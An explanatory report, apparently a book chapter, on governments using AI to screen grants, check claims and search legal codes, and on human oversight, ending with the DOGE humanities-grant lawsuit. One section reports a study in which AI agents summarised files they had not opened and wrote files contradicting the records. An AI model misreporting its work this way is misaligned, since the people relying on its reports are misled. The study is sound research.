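La Caixa's health research program receives 500 to 700 applications a year and funds roughly one in twenty. The foundation uses AI to try to remove those with little chance of funding before sending the rest to about 200 expert reviewers, which is a narrower use than scoring every proposal.

The system uses three classifiers, not a prompted chatbot. They learned from the full texts of past proposals and the scores reviewers gave them. The system flags a proposal only if all three classifiers place it in the lowest group. Two people who have served on earlier selection committees then look at it briefly, and if either has a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes to full review.

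In 2022, the foundation ran this process in secret alongside the normal competition, so it could see what would have happened to each proposal.

| | 2022, hidden trial | 2023, real use |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 546 | 493 |
| Flagged by all three classifiers | 116 | 98 |
| Rescued by a human reviewer | 30 | 35 |
| Removed | 86 (on paper only) | 63 |

One of the 86 proposals later won funding in the normal competition. Removing 86 of the 546 at random would probably have eliminated about four winners, so the process did better than chance. But it would have rejected a project that the foundation's experts thought worth funding, and both human checkers had agreed with the rejection. The checkers also received 13 proposals that the classifiers had not flagged, and they rejected one that later won funding.

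Both projects were unlike the ones that usually succeed in the competition. Classifiers trained on past winners are likely to have trouble with unusual ideas, and the experienced people checking them may too.

We can learn less about errors from the 2023 results. None of the 35 rescued proposals won funding, which suggests that the classifiers were often right about them. But the 63 removed proposals never went to full review, so nobody knows whether any would have won. To keep measuring this kind of error, a funder has to send some flagged proposals to full review.

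The algorithm also reduces the reviewing work only modestly. Each flagged proposal gets two short checks, so the foundation needed 196 checks to avoid 63 full reviews. Some evaluators doubted that this was worthwhile and suggested a lottery among the proposals that passed the first screening. La Caixa rejected that idea because too many immature proposals would still get through. Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz report in *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment* that the foundation has continued to use the algorithm.

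An Indian government program got worse results from a prompted language model. The program wanted research on policy rather than technology, and a committee had already chosen 323 of 959 proposals for the next stage. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with keyword lists that people had written for this program.

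| | Keyword lists | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 79% | 46% |
| Precision | 69% | 61% |
| Committee's choices missed | 68 | 175 |

If the program had relied on the model, more than half of the proposals that the committee wanted would never have reached an expert. The model tended to exclude too many proposals, the opposite of ChatGPT's error in the humanities review. The researchers had set the model up to be strict and added rules that automatically excluded proposals containing certain phrases, so some of the 175 misses may come from those rules. Nagarajappa and colleagues do not name the model, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do. It does show that a good keyword list can outperform a badly tuned model when the category has a recognizable vocabulary.

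### Checking claims against invoices

Portugal also used a language model to help check about 80,000 claims from people who had made their homes more energy-efficient. A typical claim came with eleven documents, and reviewers had to complete a checklist of more than 80 items. The government was paying for things like windows and solar panels, so the questions were mostly factual, such as whether the name on the invoice matched the applicant's and whether the amounts matched.

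OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted these details from the documents, and the software compared them with the application form. If they matched, the reviewer saw "No Verification Needed". Otherwise, the item went to a person. About 10% of the documents were in formats the system could not handle, and people checked those by hand.

Marques and colleagues examined about 7,000 of these checks from 200 applications. The output was accurate in 88% of them, and most of the errors were minor, such as a misspelling or a false alarm. The system seldom missed a real discrepancy, a more serious error because it could lead a reviewer to approve a bad claim. Reviewers could safely skip about 76% of the checks.

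Processing the whole set took less than three weeks and cost about nine cents per application, or some €7,200 in total. Reviewers then worked about 20% faster. People still had to do the rest of the review, so the gain was much smaller than the software's speed might suggest. The share of applicants who appealed also fell, from 25.8% to 20.4%. The software may not explain all of this drop, since reviewers may also have improved with practice and later claims may have been easier.

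In the Portuguese program for companies, the same model had the less factual task of deciding which of a company's planned activities were eligible and whether each was "marketing" or "organizational". It agreed with reviewers about 70% of the time, and it tended to agree more with the applicants' own labels. Companies have a reason to describe their plans in the way most likely to win funding, so a model that accepts those descriptions too readily would favor applicants who write persuasively.

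### Searching a legal code

The strongest results come from legal search. Stanford University's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) built the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) to find every provision in a body of law that fits a description. The tool divides the law into small units and attaches to each one the headings, definitions and cross-references a lawyer would need to understand it. A language model then classifies each unit separately.

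In *What Is the Law?*, Surani, Gailmard and colleagues tested STARA against three lists that people had already compiled, including one of federal crimes. On the federal crimes list, STARA's recall was 99.8% and its precision was 98%. General research tools from Google and OpenAI had precision of 89% and 88%, but recall of only 14% and 4%. They seem designed to find a limited number of useful sources, not to go through thousands of sections. According to Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI survey tool from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, returned 121 provisions that did not exist, more than half of its list.

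The researchers also took STARA apart to see which features mattered.

| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a basic prompt | 58% | 99.0% |
| With a better prompt | 76% | 98.7% |
| With a better prompt and basic legal context | 96% | 98.4% |
| Full system | 96% | 99.8% |

Even the basic version missed very little because it read everything, but about four in ten of the provisions it flagged did not belong. Better instructions removed many of these false positives, and adding the surrounding legal context removed most of the rest. This suggests that a better prompt alone might not have been enough for the humanities grants if ChatGPT still received only a few lines about each project.

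The recall figure is also limited because no test can count a crime that neither people nor software has found. Lists made by people are often incomplete. When San Francisco officials wanted to count the city's commissions, STARA found all 111 that they knew about and 33 more.

Lawyers at the US Labor Department spend months compiling a survey of state rules on unemployment insurance. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) turned this survey into a test for AI systems. A standard system that retrieves passages and gives them to a model answered 70% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) then tested STARA and found that many of its apparent errors were rules the lawyers had left out. After corrections to the answer key, its accuracy was 92%. Such corrections are necessary, but they can inflate a tool's measured accuracy if researchers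 recheck only the disagreements, because a mistake that the tool and the lawyers share will still count as correct. The Stanford group that created the test also built STARA, so a test by outsiders would be valuable.

### Pruning San Francisco's reports

San Francisco's laws and resolutions contain about 16 million words, and many of them order city departments to write reports. The city attorney, David Chiu, worked with RegLab to find these requirements. The team first wrote a clear definition of a mandated report, according to Apolitical, a publication for public servants. STARA then found 528 mandated reports.

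Some of the reporting requirements were clearly out of date. One required the head of public works to report every two years on newspaper racks, the stands where people once bought papers. Another required quarterly reports from a redevelopment agency that had since changed drastically.

*Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes how city lawyers asked the departments which reports were obsolete or duplicated others. The tool did not decide which ones to drop. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's Office, the city had the power to amend 488 of the duties, and the proposal was to delete or change about 176 (36%) of them. Chiu said the city would probably never have attempted the project without STARA because the city's code is so long.

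In July 2026, the city's Board of Supervisors passed the resulting 362-page ordinance by seven votes to four. Mission Local (2026) reported that opponents thought it covered too much for a single vote and worried about changes to reports on surveillance. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the ordinance removed obsolete provisions but required departments to write fewer reports, and less often. Supervisor Myrna Melgar, who voted against it, agreed that the code needed regular cleaning but said these changes went further.

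The opponents objected to the city's choices, not to errors in the search. A department may sincerely consider a report useless because it finds the report a burden to write, while residents use that report to monitor the department. Even a perfect list of reports could not have settled that disagreement, but the list did let the supervisors see what they were voting on.

### Is finding a passage easier than judging merit?

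It is usually easier to check what a legal code requires than to judge a research proposal. Anyone can read a section of the code to see whether it requires a department to write a report. To judge a research proposal, a reviewer has to predict whether the work will succeed, decide how much it would matter, and compare it with other projects. Experts disagree about all of this, and reading the proposal doesn't settle the disagreement.

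But when Surani and colleagues checked how accurately and completely STARA described each crime and its penalties, it scored 0.76 out of 1, well below its scores for finding the crimes. An agency could therefore have a nearly complete list of provisions with a fair number of mistakes in the summaries.

Some searches also require judgment. For example, the models that looked for deliberative passages in White House papers had to interpret each sentence, and they often flagged the wrong ones. The humanities-grant prompt didn't define DEI, so ChatGPT had no agreed fact to find, even though the task resembled a search.

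### Agents that leave the work undone

In all of these reviews, someone decided in advance what the model should read and which questions it should answer. Agencies are also starting to consider agents, which are models that can open files, write documents and run code over many steps. An agent can choose which records to read, so it may skip some.

Kozachek and Srivastava (*Read and Ignore*, 2026) built four imitation public-service workplaces that handled a city budget, hospital staffing, a college course catalog and waterway monitoring. Each contained problems that an attentive employee could find in the files, such as a review awaiting a decision or a gap in the data. They ran ten models 2,400 times with different instructions.

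When the instructions let agents choose their work, they read the records in 97% of runs but wrote nothing in more than 80%. When the researchers asked for a short summary of the files, agents produced something in 86% of runs but opened the main records in only half. A person who received one of these summaries might reasonably assume that the agent had read the files.

Most models still did little when given a more realistic instruction, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most useful agent in this test, working on at least one of the real problems in 87% of its runs. But its work also needed the most checking, because in 35% of its runs it also wrote a file that contradicted the records, for example by giving a wrong budget figure.

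The agents could not ask questions, and in about a third of the open-ended runs they stated that they needed an instruction. Some of their inaction was therefore sensible. Most of the models were also small or more than a year old, so current ones may do considerably better. The researchers' university used the test to choose an assistant for advising applicants. It picked Mistral Small, one of the least productive models, because none of the few files that model wrote contradicted the records.

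## Do the officials who sign off catch the model's errors?

Agencies often answer criticism of these tools by saying that a person makes the final decision. VA said its staff had reviewed every contract on the "munchable" list, and HHS says its analysts approve every redaction. These checks protect people only if the reviewers notice when the model is wrong. In recent experiments, researchers gave caseworkers, doctors and law students some mistaken recommendations from language models along with correct ones. Many accepted the mistaken ones, but in one carefully designed trial, reviewers made fewer mistakes with a model's help than without it.

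### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of error that it causes. People make omission errors when they fail to act because the system gave no alert. For example, an analyst might release a confidential page because the software hadn't marked it. They make commission errors when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when an official cancels a grant to digitize concert tapes because a spreadsheet labels it DEI.

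Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see, whether it came from a machine or a person. It is strongest when several answers seem plausible, as they often do with a disputed category like DEI.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect with 410 paid online workers. In the main experiment, groups of five labeled 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines, choosing from 20 themes. A majority of the group chose only 40% of GPT-4's labels when workers saw no suggestions, but 81% to 87% when they were shown those labels. Workers marked "basing decisions on data" as a motive in four excerpts without the suggestions and in 19 with them.

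The excerpts often had no single right answer, so some suggestions may have reminded people of themes they had overlooked. But the suggestions also made GPT-4 look more accurate. Its average F1 score was 0.47 when measured against the labels of people who had worked alone, and 0.79 when measured against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The same problem may have affected SAGE's second test.

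GPT-4's labels didn't save time either. People took 54 seconds per excerpt on their own and 66 to 79 seconds with the labels, partly because they also answered a question about how helpful the labels were.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits such as food stamps. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the eligibility rules. The researchers showed 94 of the caseworkers a chatbot's suggestion with each question and controlled how many of the suggestions were wrong.

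The table gives the share of correct answers on the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All | 38% | 73% | 19% |

The caseworkers' accuracy nearly doubled when they received good advice and halved when they received bad advice. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, which most caseworkers could have answered correctly without help.

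On the easy questions, a correct suggestion raised the caseworkers' accuracy by about 10 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by about 45. A chatbot would therefore have to be right more than 81% of the time to improve their accuracy, compared with 17% on the hard questions. The easy group had only four questions, so these thresholds are rough, but they suggest that a mediocre model does the most damage where reviewers already know the answer.

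The caseworkers could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. Their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy had a correlation of 0.04 with its true accuracy, and they said they followed its suggestions about 70% of the time, regardless of how accurate it was. They also rejected many correct suggestions, and got about a third of the hard questions wrong even when the chatbot was always right.

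Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so the trial measures only how well people catch errors from memory. Caseworkers with a policy manual might have done better. But an official who sees only a label and a one-line rationale is in much the same position as the caseworkers in the trial.

Training people to use AI doesn't solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

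The doctors given advice with planted errors chose the right main diagnosis 76% of the time, compared with 91% for the others. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the first group's accuracy on the altered ones was about 62%. Doctors resisted most of the bad advice, but the errors led to a substantial number of wrong diagnoses.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, official guidance and manuals. He argues that most research contradicts the policies' basic assumption that people can reliably do the checking expected of them.

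People follow bad advice, and when they override a system, they often make the decision worse. Judges in several parts of the US, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

Green then argues that these policies can do harm. The promise of human review reassures the public, so an agency can adopt a flawed tool that it would otherwise have to fix or abandon. The promise also shifts blame to front-line employees. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

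It is also contradictory to adopt a system because it outperforms employees and then ask the same employees to check it. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. If staff would have to reverse many of a tool's decisions, Green thinks the agency should improve the tool or stop using it. Before using a tool, he would require agencies to show that both it and the planned oversight work, and to get public approval.

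The trials with caseworkers and doctors support Green's claim that people miss errors. They don't test his claim that oversight rules make flawed tools acceptable, which depends on examples like Detroit.

### A review that worked

Human review without AI can also be poor. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can rule by default for the company that sued. In California, fewer than 9% of defendants in debt cases respond, so the court's own staff may be the only people looking for mistakes. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues checked 100 requests for default judgments at one California court (*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). Six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 100 on the grounds the researchers examined.

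The researchers built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the company sued in time. GPT-4.1 first picks out relevant quotations and tables from the court filings. The software then confirms that they appear in the originals before the model writes its recommendation. A reviewer can click on a quotation to see it highlighted on its original page.

Sixty-six law students took an 80-minute training session and each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Some used the assistant and the others worked alone.

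| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy per requirement | About 88% | About 93% |
| Defects caught, out of 105 | 81 | 87 |
| Valid items wrongly rejected | About 155 | About 85 |
| Average time per requirement | 49 seconds | 36 seconds |

The counts are calculated from the rates Worledge and colleagues report for each requirement, and each defect is counted once for every student who reviewed the case. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Students caught only a few more defects overall, and for the debtor's address they caught slightly fewer, 16 of 24 instead of 18.

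*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) says the hope behind oversight rules is that a person and a system will decide better together than either would alone. This happened when students checked the date of the last payment. They were right 78% of the time alone and 88% with the assistant, which was right 86% of the time on its own. But when they compared the amounts in two court forms, the assistant alone scored 93% and the students using it scored 90%, so they must have replaced some of its correct answers with wrong ones.

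Green's point that checking can be harder than deciding applies less here. It takes time to find a payment date in 55 pages of filings, but anyone can check a highlighted date in seconds. A lawyer checking whether a housing regulation follows the best reading of a statute, however, has to redo most of the analysis. Quotations are therefore likely to help more with factual requirements than with legal or political judgments.

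The two sides also partly agree. Green acknowledges that staff using a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. Worledge and colleagues tested their assistant before any court adopted it and plan a year-long study in a real court, which is close to what Green recommends. They also warn that people might check less carefully after months of use, which a four-hour session can't show.

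### Trials in working agencies

A trial in Colorado's unemployment office had less encouraging results, even though the staff liked the tool. The tool suggested questions for adjudicators to send to workers and employers who gave conflicting accounts of a lost job. Eight adjudicators wrote 788 sets of questions, some with the tool and some without. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference in speed or quality between the two groups of question sets. All eight adjudicators said it was important to edit the tool's drafts.

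Magesh and colleagues found that the office's quality reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions adjudicators had originally sent in the same cases, by 54% to 31%. But reviewers also preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial to the original ones, by 56% to 26%, so the first result alone doesn't show that the tool helped. The participants may have been unusually skilled, or taken more care because they were in a trial. Two adjudicators who said the tool often suggested new topics did write better questions with it, so it may help weaker staff most.

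*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest trial, which involved 1,559 judges in Pakistan. Some judges received an AI assistant and training designed for it, some received the assistant and a general course, and the rest received only the general course. At typical levels of exposure to the assistant with its own training, districts resolved about 6.3% more cases, and appeals fell slightly. The training steered judges toward tasks such as editing their text and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. The trial is good evidence that officials can use a model productively, but appeals measure errors only indirectly, and the judges weren't approving a list of recommendations.

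### What reviewers need

Time is the easiest condition to measure. DOGE said that HUD had used SweetREX to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulations in under two weeks, but the number of people who checked those decisions is unknown. Three people working on nothing else for ten eight-hour days would have had about 13 minutes per section. One person would have had about four minutes, and ten people about 44.

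Worledge's research assistants needed an average of 14 minutes to check a debt case against written guidelines. Thirteen minutes might be enough to confirm that a rule concerns an abolished office, but would rarely be enough to read a complicated section and its statutes and then apply nine legal and policy tests.

Reviewers also need the document itself. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust a system more even when it was wrong. A rationale such as ChatGPT's sentence about Dutch colonial culture argues for the label, but a reviewer needs a quotation linked to the full file to check it. Even an accurate quotation can mislead if the next page contradicts it, so the reviewer must be able to read the rest.

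Experts are less likely than novices to accept an AI's wrong suggestions, but they still do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and very experienced ones' from 82% to 46%. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the later ones. An official who finds no mistakes in the first few rows of a spreadsheet could likewise trust the rest too readily.

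*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time in an identification task, compared with 18% for members of the public. Among the Los Angeles caseworkers, however, years of experience made little difference. They cover many benefit programs, so long service may not have made them experts in this one.

An expert who finds an error must also have the authority to correct it. DOGE's officials overruled McDonald when he questioned the rationales for the humanities grants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) links the size of automation bias to the task, the interface and accountability. SweetREX required a longer explanation to save a section than to delete one, which may therefore have made reviewers less likely to object.

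McDonald did not know that a model wrote the rationales. Reviewers who do know can ask what text it read and what instructions it received. But disclosure alone may not make them more skeptical. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people accepted about as many suggestions with an on-screen label saying they came from AI as without one.

Finally, the outcome can depend on what happens when a reviewer does nothing. In the earlier example of 1,200 documents, the less specific model flagged 330, 216 of them wrongly. Suppose reviewers have time to read half of the 330 and correct every mistake they find. If silence counts as approval, as it did for deletions in SweetREX, about 108 wrong flags take effect unread. If every flag needs a signature, none of those take effect, but neither do about 57 correct flags. An agency deciding whether to end people's funding should usually require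 signatures, because it can return to the unread files later.

### Interpreting the override rate

The override rate is the share of a model's labels that reviewers change. Agencies can record it easily, and it can show that reviewers are changing nothing, but it doesn't measure how many errors they miss.

Suppose the reviewers read all 330 flagged documents, reverse 30% of the 216 wrong flags, and leave the correct ones alone. They fix about 65 errors and miss about 151, so 57% of the documents still on the list don't belong there. Yet their override rate is 20%, which might look like evidence of careful checking.

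The more specific model in the same example flagged about 125 documents, 11 of them wrongly. Reviewers who caught all 11 would have an override rate of 9%. The override rate can therefore be lower for perfect reviewers of a good model than for poor reviewers of a bad one.

People can also change labels that were right. The Los Angeles caseworkers departed from the chatbot's advice about 30% of the time, and about equally often whether it was good or bad. In Schroeder's experiment, a majority of people working alone left out 60% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 13% to 19% among people who could see the labels. GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases, so the lower figure reflects anchoring.

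A single rate can also hide which labels reviewers question. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores. A "Yes" or "No" label has no middle range, so reviewers can't tell from it which documents need a closer look.

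If officials almost never override a model, it may be very accurate, or they may not really be checking its work. A blind check of a random set of documents, like the one that would test HHS's redactions, can show which is true. Nobody could name an override in the humanities-grant review, but the model's accuracy can't explain that, because the list still described tapes of Boston Pops concerts as DEI.

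## Who is legally responsible for a decision a model shaped?

In the humanities-grant case, McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the government had cancelled the grants unlawfully and could not blame ChatGPT for the cancellations. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was not a defendant. The plaintiffs sued Fox and Cavanaugh only in their official capacities, and neither has to pay damages. The ruling is on appeal, and other courts don't have to follow it because McMahon is a trial judge.

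### The ChatGPT defense

The government's lawyers had described ChatGPT as a way to bring out context. McMahon took this to mean that they blamed the software for any discrimination, although they did not claim that much in the words she quotes from their brief. She compared the argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." She added that lawyers who file briefs citing cases that a chatbot invented could offer the same excuse, and that courts punish them anyway.

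The judge held the government responsible because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Later in the opinion, she stated a broader rule that depends on adoption alone. Once the government adopts a model's classifications as part of an official action, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes."

The broader rule matters when an agency buys a finished tool from a company that chose the model and wrote the prompts. The agency would still be legally responsible for any labels it acted on. Having an official check the labels might prevent an unlawful decision, but it wouldn't remove the agency's responsibility, because an official who reads and approves a label has adopted it.

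### DOGE had no authority

Congress gave the power to award NEH grants to the agency's chair and gave DOGE no power over them. McMahon therefore ruled that the cancellations were ultra vires, or beyond an official's legal powers.

The government had weakened its own position in a separate lawsuit over DOGE's records. Its top Supreme Court lawyer, Solicitor General D. John Sauer, had argued that DOGE did not have to release records because its authority was "purely advisory". But an adviser can't overrule the person it advises, and Fox and Cavanaugh had rejected McDonald's request to spare some of the grants. The president's orders didn't help the government either. They gave DOGE's teams the job of advising agency heads, and an executive order can't create a power that Congress withheld.

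Claims of this kind rarely succeed. The challengers must show that no statute rules out court review, that they have no other adequate way to sue, and that the officials plainly exceeded their powers. In 2025, McMahon found that the plaintiffs were not yet likely to win on this ground. She ruled for them after they obtained the emails and testimony, including McDonald's message telling DOGE that it was "your decision".

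### Free speech

The First Amendment lets the government choose its own message but limits how it can treat other people's speech. McMahon therefore had to decide whether a book or film that NEH funds is government or private speech. Grant holders own the copyright in their work, and NEH's terms require a notice that the views are not necessarily the agency's. She concluded that the speech was private and that the government could not withdraw a grant because it disliked the views expressed. She treated DEI as one such view, that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable.

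Many of the flagged projects, such as an edition of Roman laws, took no position on DEI. This didn't help the government, because the ruling depended on why officials had acted. McMahon relied on *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), in which the Supreme Court sided with a police officer whose superiors demoted him because they wrongly believed he was supporting a candidate for mayor. Cancelling a grant over a mistaken DEI label was therefore as unlawful as cancelling one over a correct label. With a more accurate model, DOGE might have cancelled fewer grants, but its reason for cancelling them would still have been unlawful.

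For the about 400 grants with no DEI label, McMahon found that the government had penalized people for a perceived association with the Biden administration. McDonald had testified that the aim was a "clean slate". McMahon's reasoning is less convincing here, since a scholar whose proposal persuades a panel of experts has not taken a political side in any ordinary sense. But Cavanaugh's spreadsheet was titled "Biden Grants", and the government did not claim to have judged the projects on their scholarly merit.

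### Equal protection

The Fifth Amendment also prevents the federal government from discriminating by race and certain other traits. If officials classify people by race, ethnicity, national origin or religion, they must pass a test called strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a classification narrowly designed to serve it. The test for classifications by sex is somewhat easier to pass.

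McMahon found such classifications in Fox's keyword list, his testimony and ChatGPT's rationales. She counted hundreds of cases in which ChatGPT answered "Yes" solely because a project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected trait. For example, it flagged an edition of Harriet Beecher Stowe's religious writings because they focused on women's religious experience. DOGE kept grants about Victorian poets, a German philosopher and an Italian composer, but apparently none about Indigenous Americans.

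The government denied that it had classified grants by protected traits and said it wanted to reward merit and cut waste. McMahon replied that nobody had compared the projects' merit, and that a person's race or religion doesn't measure waste. She thought the cancellations would fail even the most lenient legal test, which requires only a rational link to a legitimate goal.

The equal protection ground may be easier to dispute on appeal than the lack of authority. Fox sorted projects by subject, while the best-known equal protection cases concern people treated worse because of their own race or sex. Under his test, a white historian could lose a grant for a book about Black history. The plaintiffs can answer that Fox openly made race the reason for ending a benefit, whatever the recipient's race.

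### What would change without ChatGPT

Most of the judgment would stand if Fox had never opened ChatGPT.

| Ground | Main evidence | Without ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No authority | DOGE chose the grants and overruled McDonald | Would stand |
| Free speech, DEI grants | Officials cancelled projects for a view they thought the projects expressed | Would stand, perhaps for fewer grants |
| Free speech, other Biden-era grants | Officials wanted a "clean slate" | Would stand |
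| Equal protection | The keyword list, Fox's testimony and ChatGPT's rationales | Would probably stand, with less evidence |

The equal protection ruling depends most on ChatGPT, whose written rationales labeled individual grants DEI because they concerned Black children or a woman writer. Officials who discriminate seldom leave such a clear record of their reasons. Even without the rationales, Fox's testimony about the Colfax Massacre film might have been enough to support the ruling.

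### Can the government choose what to fund?

The government's strongest argument is that it doesn't have to pay for speech it disagrees with. Awarding grants always involves favoring some ideas over others, and voters may expect a new president to change which ideas are favored. The Supreme Court has upheld a ban on using tax-deductible donations for substantial lobbying, as well as rules that kept abortion out of federally funded family-planning projects. The government also quoted Justice Rehnquist, who wrote that a change of administration is a "perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reconsider its programs.

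McMahon accepted that a new administration may set different priorities for future grants. But in both of the earlier cases Congress had written the limits, whereas here it had told NEH to support work on minority and tribal communities. She also noted that Rehnquist wrote in his next sentence that the agency must stay "within the bounds established by Congress".

Sauer took the same argument to the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Thakur*, a case about research grants at the University of California. In June 2025, a district court had ordered three agencies to reinstate grants for a whole class of researchers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, granted part of the government's request to pause that order and refused the rest, according to Christen's opinion in *Thakur v. Trump*. All three judges thought the agencies had probably violated the First Amendment. They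 distinguished declining to fund a program at all from turning down particular applicants because of their views.

Sauer told the justices that the decision would "hamstring every future administration". The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in 2026, with no noted dissents. The National Science Foundation and NEH must therefore keep funding $59 million in grants for now, according to a Bloomberg report in Mint.

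The researchers' lawyer called the Ninth Circuit's ruling an important precedent. It helps the humanities scholars, because McMahon based her account of DEI as a viewpoint on it. But the Supreme Court doesn't decide who is right when it declines a case, and the Ninth Circuit ruled only on what was likely, before a full trial.

The agencies also made strange choices without a chatbot. The researchers said that a search for words such as "diversity" had picked up projects with "Leaf Diversity" and "Diversity Within the Legume Rhizobia Mutualism" in their titles.

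### Which court handles the money?

The government also argued that the humanities scholars had sued in the wrong court. The Tucker Act sends most contract claims against the United States for more than $10,000 to the Court of Federal Claims. The government considers a dispute over a cancelled grant to be a contract dispute.

McMahon asked where the plaintiffs' rights came from and what they wanted the court to do. Their rights came from the Constitution and the NEH statute, and they wanted her to undo the cancellations rather than award them money. The Court of Federal Claims can't order the cancellations undone. If the government were right, she wrote, no court could hear the constitutional claims.

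The government still has a serious argument on appeal. In a 2025 emergency order, the Supreme Court paused a ruling that had reversed the cancellation of health research grants. Justice Barrett, who cast the deciding vote, thought challenges to the cancellations themselves probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. McMahon distinguished that case because the claims there did not rest on the Constitution and because emergency orders don't settle the law.

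### What the scholars won

McMahon declared the cancellations void and ordered the government to withdraw the notices and tell every affected grant holder about the ruling in writing. The government can't give the money to others on the basis of the cancellations, or end the same grants again for the same or similar reasons. It can still end a grant on lawful grounds specific to that grant.

The order covers a class of about 1,400 grant holders. The government had objected that a court would need to examine each grant to see whether it really involved DEI. McMahon answered that this made no difference, because DOGE had put all the grants through the same process. That shared process and the nearly identical letters made it much easier for the grant holders to sue as a group.

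The ruling voided the notice cancelling Elizabeth Kadetsky's grant, but it did not require anyone to send her the $60,000 immediately. Her year-long grant period was due to end on April 30, 2026, a week before the ruling. A scholar who wants to enforce payment may have to bring a second case in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can't hear a claim while another suit over largely the same facts is pending, so the scholar might have to wait for the first case to finish.

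The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, is now considering whether the cancellations violated equal protection, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a case page from the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* records that the scholarly associations had already started a separate appeal in August 2025. That appeal concerns the closing of NEH offices and programs, which McMahon had ruled they could not challenge. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) expected to argue that appeal on May 29, 2026.

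### Were the cancellations "arbitrary and capricious"?

McMahon did not decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious, though some press reports say the court found that they were. The phrase comes from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how US agencies make decisions. An agency must examine the relevant facts and give a satisfactory explanation for its decision. If it doesn't, a court can set the decision aside.

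The plaintiffs in *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* (2026) alleged in their amended complaint that officials had changed position without admitting it and had ignored the thousands of people who relied on funding from the National Endowment for the Humanities. But one group of plaintiffs conceded that the Supreme Court's emergency orders seemed to keep Administrative Procedure Act claims like theirs out of Judge McMahon's court. McMahon decided to wait for a full Supreme Court ruling because winning on this claim would not have given the scholars anything more.

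The mistake in the press is easy to make because McMahon lists the claim first among the plaintiffs' arguments, and in 2025 she had found that they were likely to win on it, insofar as it rested on the free speech violation. In her judgment, she did not decide whether it is arbitrary to cancel a grant because of one sentence from a chatbot.

### The health department's missing studies

Another judge did apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test in August 2026, in a case about nonexistent studies. Congress created the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program to support a range of approaches, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *Hennepin County v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). HHS cancelled nearly all of the program's grants. It then invited applications for new grants that focused less on preventing pregnancy and more on fertility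 tracking and "body literacy", according to the South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026).

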